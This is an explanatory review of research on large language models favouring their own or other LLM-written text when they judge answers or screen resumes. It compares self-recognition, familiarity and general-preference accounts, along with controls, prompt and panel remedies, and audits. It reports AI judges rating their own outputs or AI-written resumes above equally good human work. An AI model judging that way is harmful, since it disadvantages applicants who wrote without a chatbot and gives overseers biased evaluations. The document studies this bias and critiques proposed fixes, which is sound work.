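Xu and colleagues attribute the preference to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from others' text. The idea comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested it on summaries of news articles. They asked models to identify their own summaries and, separately, to judge which summaries were better. GPT-4 and Llama 2 recognized their own summaries more often than expected by chance. When they trained models to change how well the models recognized their own text, those that became better at it also favored that text more.

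Wataoka and colleagues proposed that models favor their own text because it is familiar, which would not require them to recognize it as their own. A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text is usually easy for it to predict. The better a model predicts a text, the lower the text's perplexity. They found that models rated low-perplexity answers higher than people did, whether or not the models had written them.

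A third possibility is that models favor LLM-written text in general. In *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025), models choosing between consumer products, academic papers or films tended to pick those described by an LLM over those described by a person. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues for medical text. The judges there favored AI-written answers, and this depended more on length and wording than on whether the judge could tell who had written them.

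The three explanations predict different results for resumes. If a screener favors text it recognizes as its own, it should prefer its own summaries to those written by humans or other models. A general preference for LLM text should produce a large gap against human summaries and little or no gap between models. Familiarity could produce either pattern, depending on how predictable other models' writing is to the screener. The large gaps against human text and the small, inconsistent gaps between models fit a general preference for LLM text best, and self-recognition can't explain why GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

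Xu and colleagues call self-recognition "a plausible mechanism" and support it with earlier research, including evidence that larger models recognize their own text better. They did not test whether the screeners in their study recognized summaries they had written. They could have asked each screener which summary in a pair was its own, then checked whether the preference was stronger in the pairs where it answered correctly.

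### A direct test of recognition and familiarity

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did ask judges this question, though not about resumes. Their judges checked one answer at a time against a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether a text avoided commas or a piece of code passed a particular test. For two of the three sets of tasks, a program could determine the right verdict. Pombal and colleagues took the criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway. They then compared two error rates:

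ratio = error rate on the judge's own failures / error rate on unrelated models' failures

On programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures and about 2% of other models' failures, a ratio of 20, where 1 would mean no self-preference. Part of this gap may exist because a strong model's mistakes are hard to spot, but the ratio stayed well above 1 in most groups of similarly difficult answers. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most judges had ratios only slightly above 1.

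For the nine judges with downloadable weights, Pombal and colleagues split each judge's own answers by whether the judge identified them as its own. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge recognized and 0.72 for those it did not. This is direct evidence that recognition and self-preference are linked, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. A judge might label an answer as its own because the answer looks correct, and pass it for the same reason. The link was weaker on the other tasks. The ratios for recognized and unrecognized answers were 1.16 and 1.09 on simple instructions, a difference that could be due to chance, and 1.01 and 0.78 on medical conversations.

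To test familiarity, they sorted answers into four groups by perplexity and compared judges' own answers with other models' answers in the same group. In the most predictable group, the ratio was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple instructions. Familiarity therefore does not seem to explain all of the self-preference on programming problems. The evidence comes only from that group, because too few of the judges' own answers fell into the other three. Answers within a group can also differ in how predictable they are.

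On the simple instructions, self-preference was also considerably stronger when judges chose between two answers, as Xu and colleagues' screeners did, than when they scored answers one at a time.

### How much is left after a control

A judge that gets a question wrong is likely to have trouble judging other answers to it. It may then pick its own wrong answer out of confusion rather than favoritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took cases in which the judge's answer was worse than a competing answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the same competitor, and asked the judge to choose again. The difference is the part that authorship might explain:

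excess self-preference = chance of picking its own losing answer − chance of picking another model's losing answer

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to the set-ups of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Two of Xu and colleagues' screeners were among the judges. Qwen 2.5-72B still showed excess self-preference of 10 to 20 points on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. LLaMA 3.3-70B still showed an excess of 23 points on general knowledge and 9 on programming, but no detectable excess on mathematics.

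One of the four set-ups was Panickssery and colleagues' experiment with news summaries. On one of its two datasets, GPT-4 picked its own losing summary 47% of the time, less often than the roughly 70% that the control implies for other models' losing summaries. The evidence is thin because that dataset had only 104 GPT-4 summaries and the other had 59, and because GPT-5 rather than people judged which summaries had lost. Still, it casts doubt on one of the main results behind the self-recognition account.

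This control can't rule out a general preference for LLM text, because it replaces one model's answer with another's. Applying it to resumes would require comparing human-written summaries with another model's, which Xu and colleagues didn't do.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each model then compared its own answer with those equal to it, in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured how often the model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer both times when comparing other models' answers.

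Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. A version of DeepSeek-V3 was only 2 points above its baseline. LLaMA 3.3-70B was 15 points below its baseline, although in Xu and colleagues' study it had picked its own summary over the human one almost every time. The tasks differ, but a model that favors LLM text in general, and not its own in particular, could produce both results.

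Yang and colleagues' baseline probably does not remove general preferences for a style, though they say it does. It includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. It therefore measures how consistently the judge chooses, not how much it prefers the style of its own answers. If every judge prefers LongCat's style, LongCat will appear to favor itself.

Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem by having other judges evaluate the same answer. Eight models, all newer than those in Xu and colleagues' study, answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The measure is:

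self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. All eight models did this, by 1.22 positions on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's self-preference was below average, at 0.97 positions. It placed its own answer above 99% of its competitors' answers, but the other judges also ranked Claude's answers first overall.

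This is good evidence that recent models rank their own answers higher than other models rank them, but it does not show that self-recognition is the cause. A model that tends toward caution may write cautious answers and also rank cautious answers higher, without identifying any of them as its own. When Ansari and colleagues labeled each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, the average effect fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same 200 questions. If judges were deliberately favoring their own answers, the labels should have made this easier. The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so it is unclear whether the models that wrote the answers or the other judges ranked them more accurately.

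### Two remedies for resume screening

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies on choices between a screener's own summary and the human-written one. In the first, they instructed the screener not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the resumes, and to "focus only on the quality of the content". In the second, they took a majority vote among the original screener and the two smallest models, LLaMA 3.2-1B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, which they chose because both had shown little self-preference.

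The table gives adjusted gaps in percentage points. The last column shows the gap expected if both added voters chose at random, a calculation that Xu and colleagues did not make.

| Screener | Before | With the instruction | With the vote | With two coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

The vote cut self-preference by more than half. Xu and colleagues conclude that the instruction did too, but it did so only for LLaMA 3.3-70B. The instruction reduced GPT-4o's gap by 26% and DeepSeek-V3's by 17%. With the instruction, GPT-4o would still pick its own summary about 80% of the time when measured quality is equal.

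In the first version of the paper, the instruction reduced GPT-4o's gap by 40 points, from 88 to 48. In the June 2026 version, the starting gap is lower and the final gap is higher, so the reduction is 21 points, about half as large.

Xu and colleagues take the instruction's effect as evidence that a prompt can partly disrupt self-recognition. But the instruction refers to humans and AI, not to whether the screener itself wrote a summary. The gap would also shrink if the instruction made the screener less favorable to LLM text in general. The request to focus on content could also reduce the gap by itself, by making style count for less. Separating these effects would require one instruction only to focus on content and another only about the screener's own writing.

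### Why the vote needs another test

To see why two coin flips would halve the gap, suppose the original screener picks its own summary with probability p. Its choice stands unless both other voters go against it, which happens a quarter of the time if they flip coins. The panel then picks the screener's summary with probability:

¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + p/2

The gap is twice this probability minus 1, which is (2p − 1)/2, or half the original gap. This is exact for the raw gap but approximate for the adjusted one, because adding noise to the choices could also change the regression's estimates.

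The coin flips would also weaken the screener's judgment. A screener that picks the better of two summaries 90% of the time would do so only 70% of the time on such a panel, so its advantage over chance would fall from 40 points to 20. The gap would look much smaller, but weaker summaries would win more often.

The actual vote reduced the gaps only slightly more than coin flips would. If the two small models voted independently of each other and of GPT-4o, they would need to pick the human summary only about 55% of the time to bring GPT-4o's gap down to 30. The vote could therefore have worked mostly by adding noise, with the small models leaning slightly toward human text.

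There is reason to suspect that at least one of the voters, LLaMA 3.2-3B, chooses almost at random. When Yang and colleagues gave it pairs in which one answer was clearly better, it picked the better one 51% of the time. When two answers were about equally good, it almost never made the same choice after their order was swapped, so its choices depended mainly on position. Xu and colleagues randomized the order, so votes based on position would be unrelated to authorship. LLaMA 3.2-3B also did little better than chance at ranking resumes in Chen and Xiao's experiment.

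Xu and colleagues did not report whether the vote or the instruction changed how often the screener chose the better summary. They could have checked this first on the small set of pairs for which they had human ratings. A larger check could use resumes with a known correct ranking, such as those Castleman and colleagues built.

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having LLM judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority of the five choices. Across four strongly biased models, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and they report that the judges remained about as good at identifying clearly better answers. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help. An employer could try the same majority vote with criteria for a job, though nobody has tested it on resumes written by the screener.

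Panels of stronger models also look more promising than a vote with two weak ones. On simple instructions, Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five large models from different families was at least as accurate as each member alone and generally showed less self-preference. On programming problems, GPT-5's ratio of 20 fell to about 4 when the panel judged its answers. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) combined several models' scores for image captions, which also reduced the bias without hurting performance.

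A panel can only cancel preferences that its members do not share. If GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B each favor their own style, the other two can outvote the model that wrote the text. If all three prefer LLM text to human text, they will mostly agree, and the applicant who wrote without a chatbot will still lose. This shared preference is the larger problem in Xu and colleagues' results, and tests of panels that judge only model-written text do not measure it.

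### Disclosure and audits

Xu and colleagues want regulators and hiring platforms to treat self-preference as a distinct form of algorithmic bias, alongside bias by race, gender or age. They suggest that rules could require employers to disclose whether they use AI to screen resumes and what safeguards they have. This disclosure would not tell applicants which model reads their resumes. If applicants knew, they might be encouraged to write with that model, although the evidence that this works better than using another chatbot is weak.

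Xu, Li and Jiang also propose that outside auditors measure self-preference when they check hiring systems for fairness. To separate self-preference from a general preference for LLM writing, auditors would need resumes written with other models. They would also need pairs of candidates whose correct order they know, because a vendor could otherwise improve its self-preference score by adding random votes.
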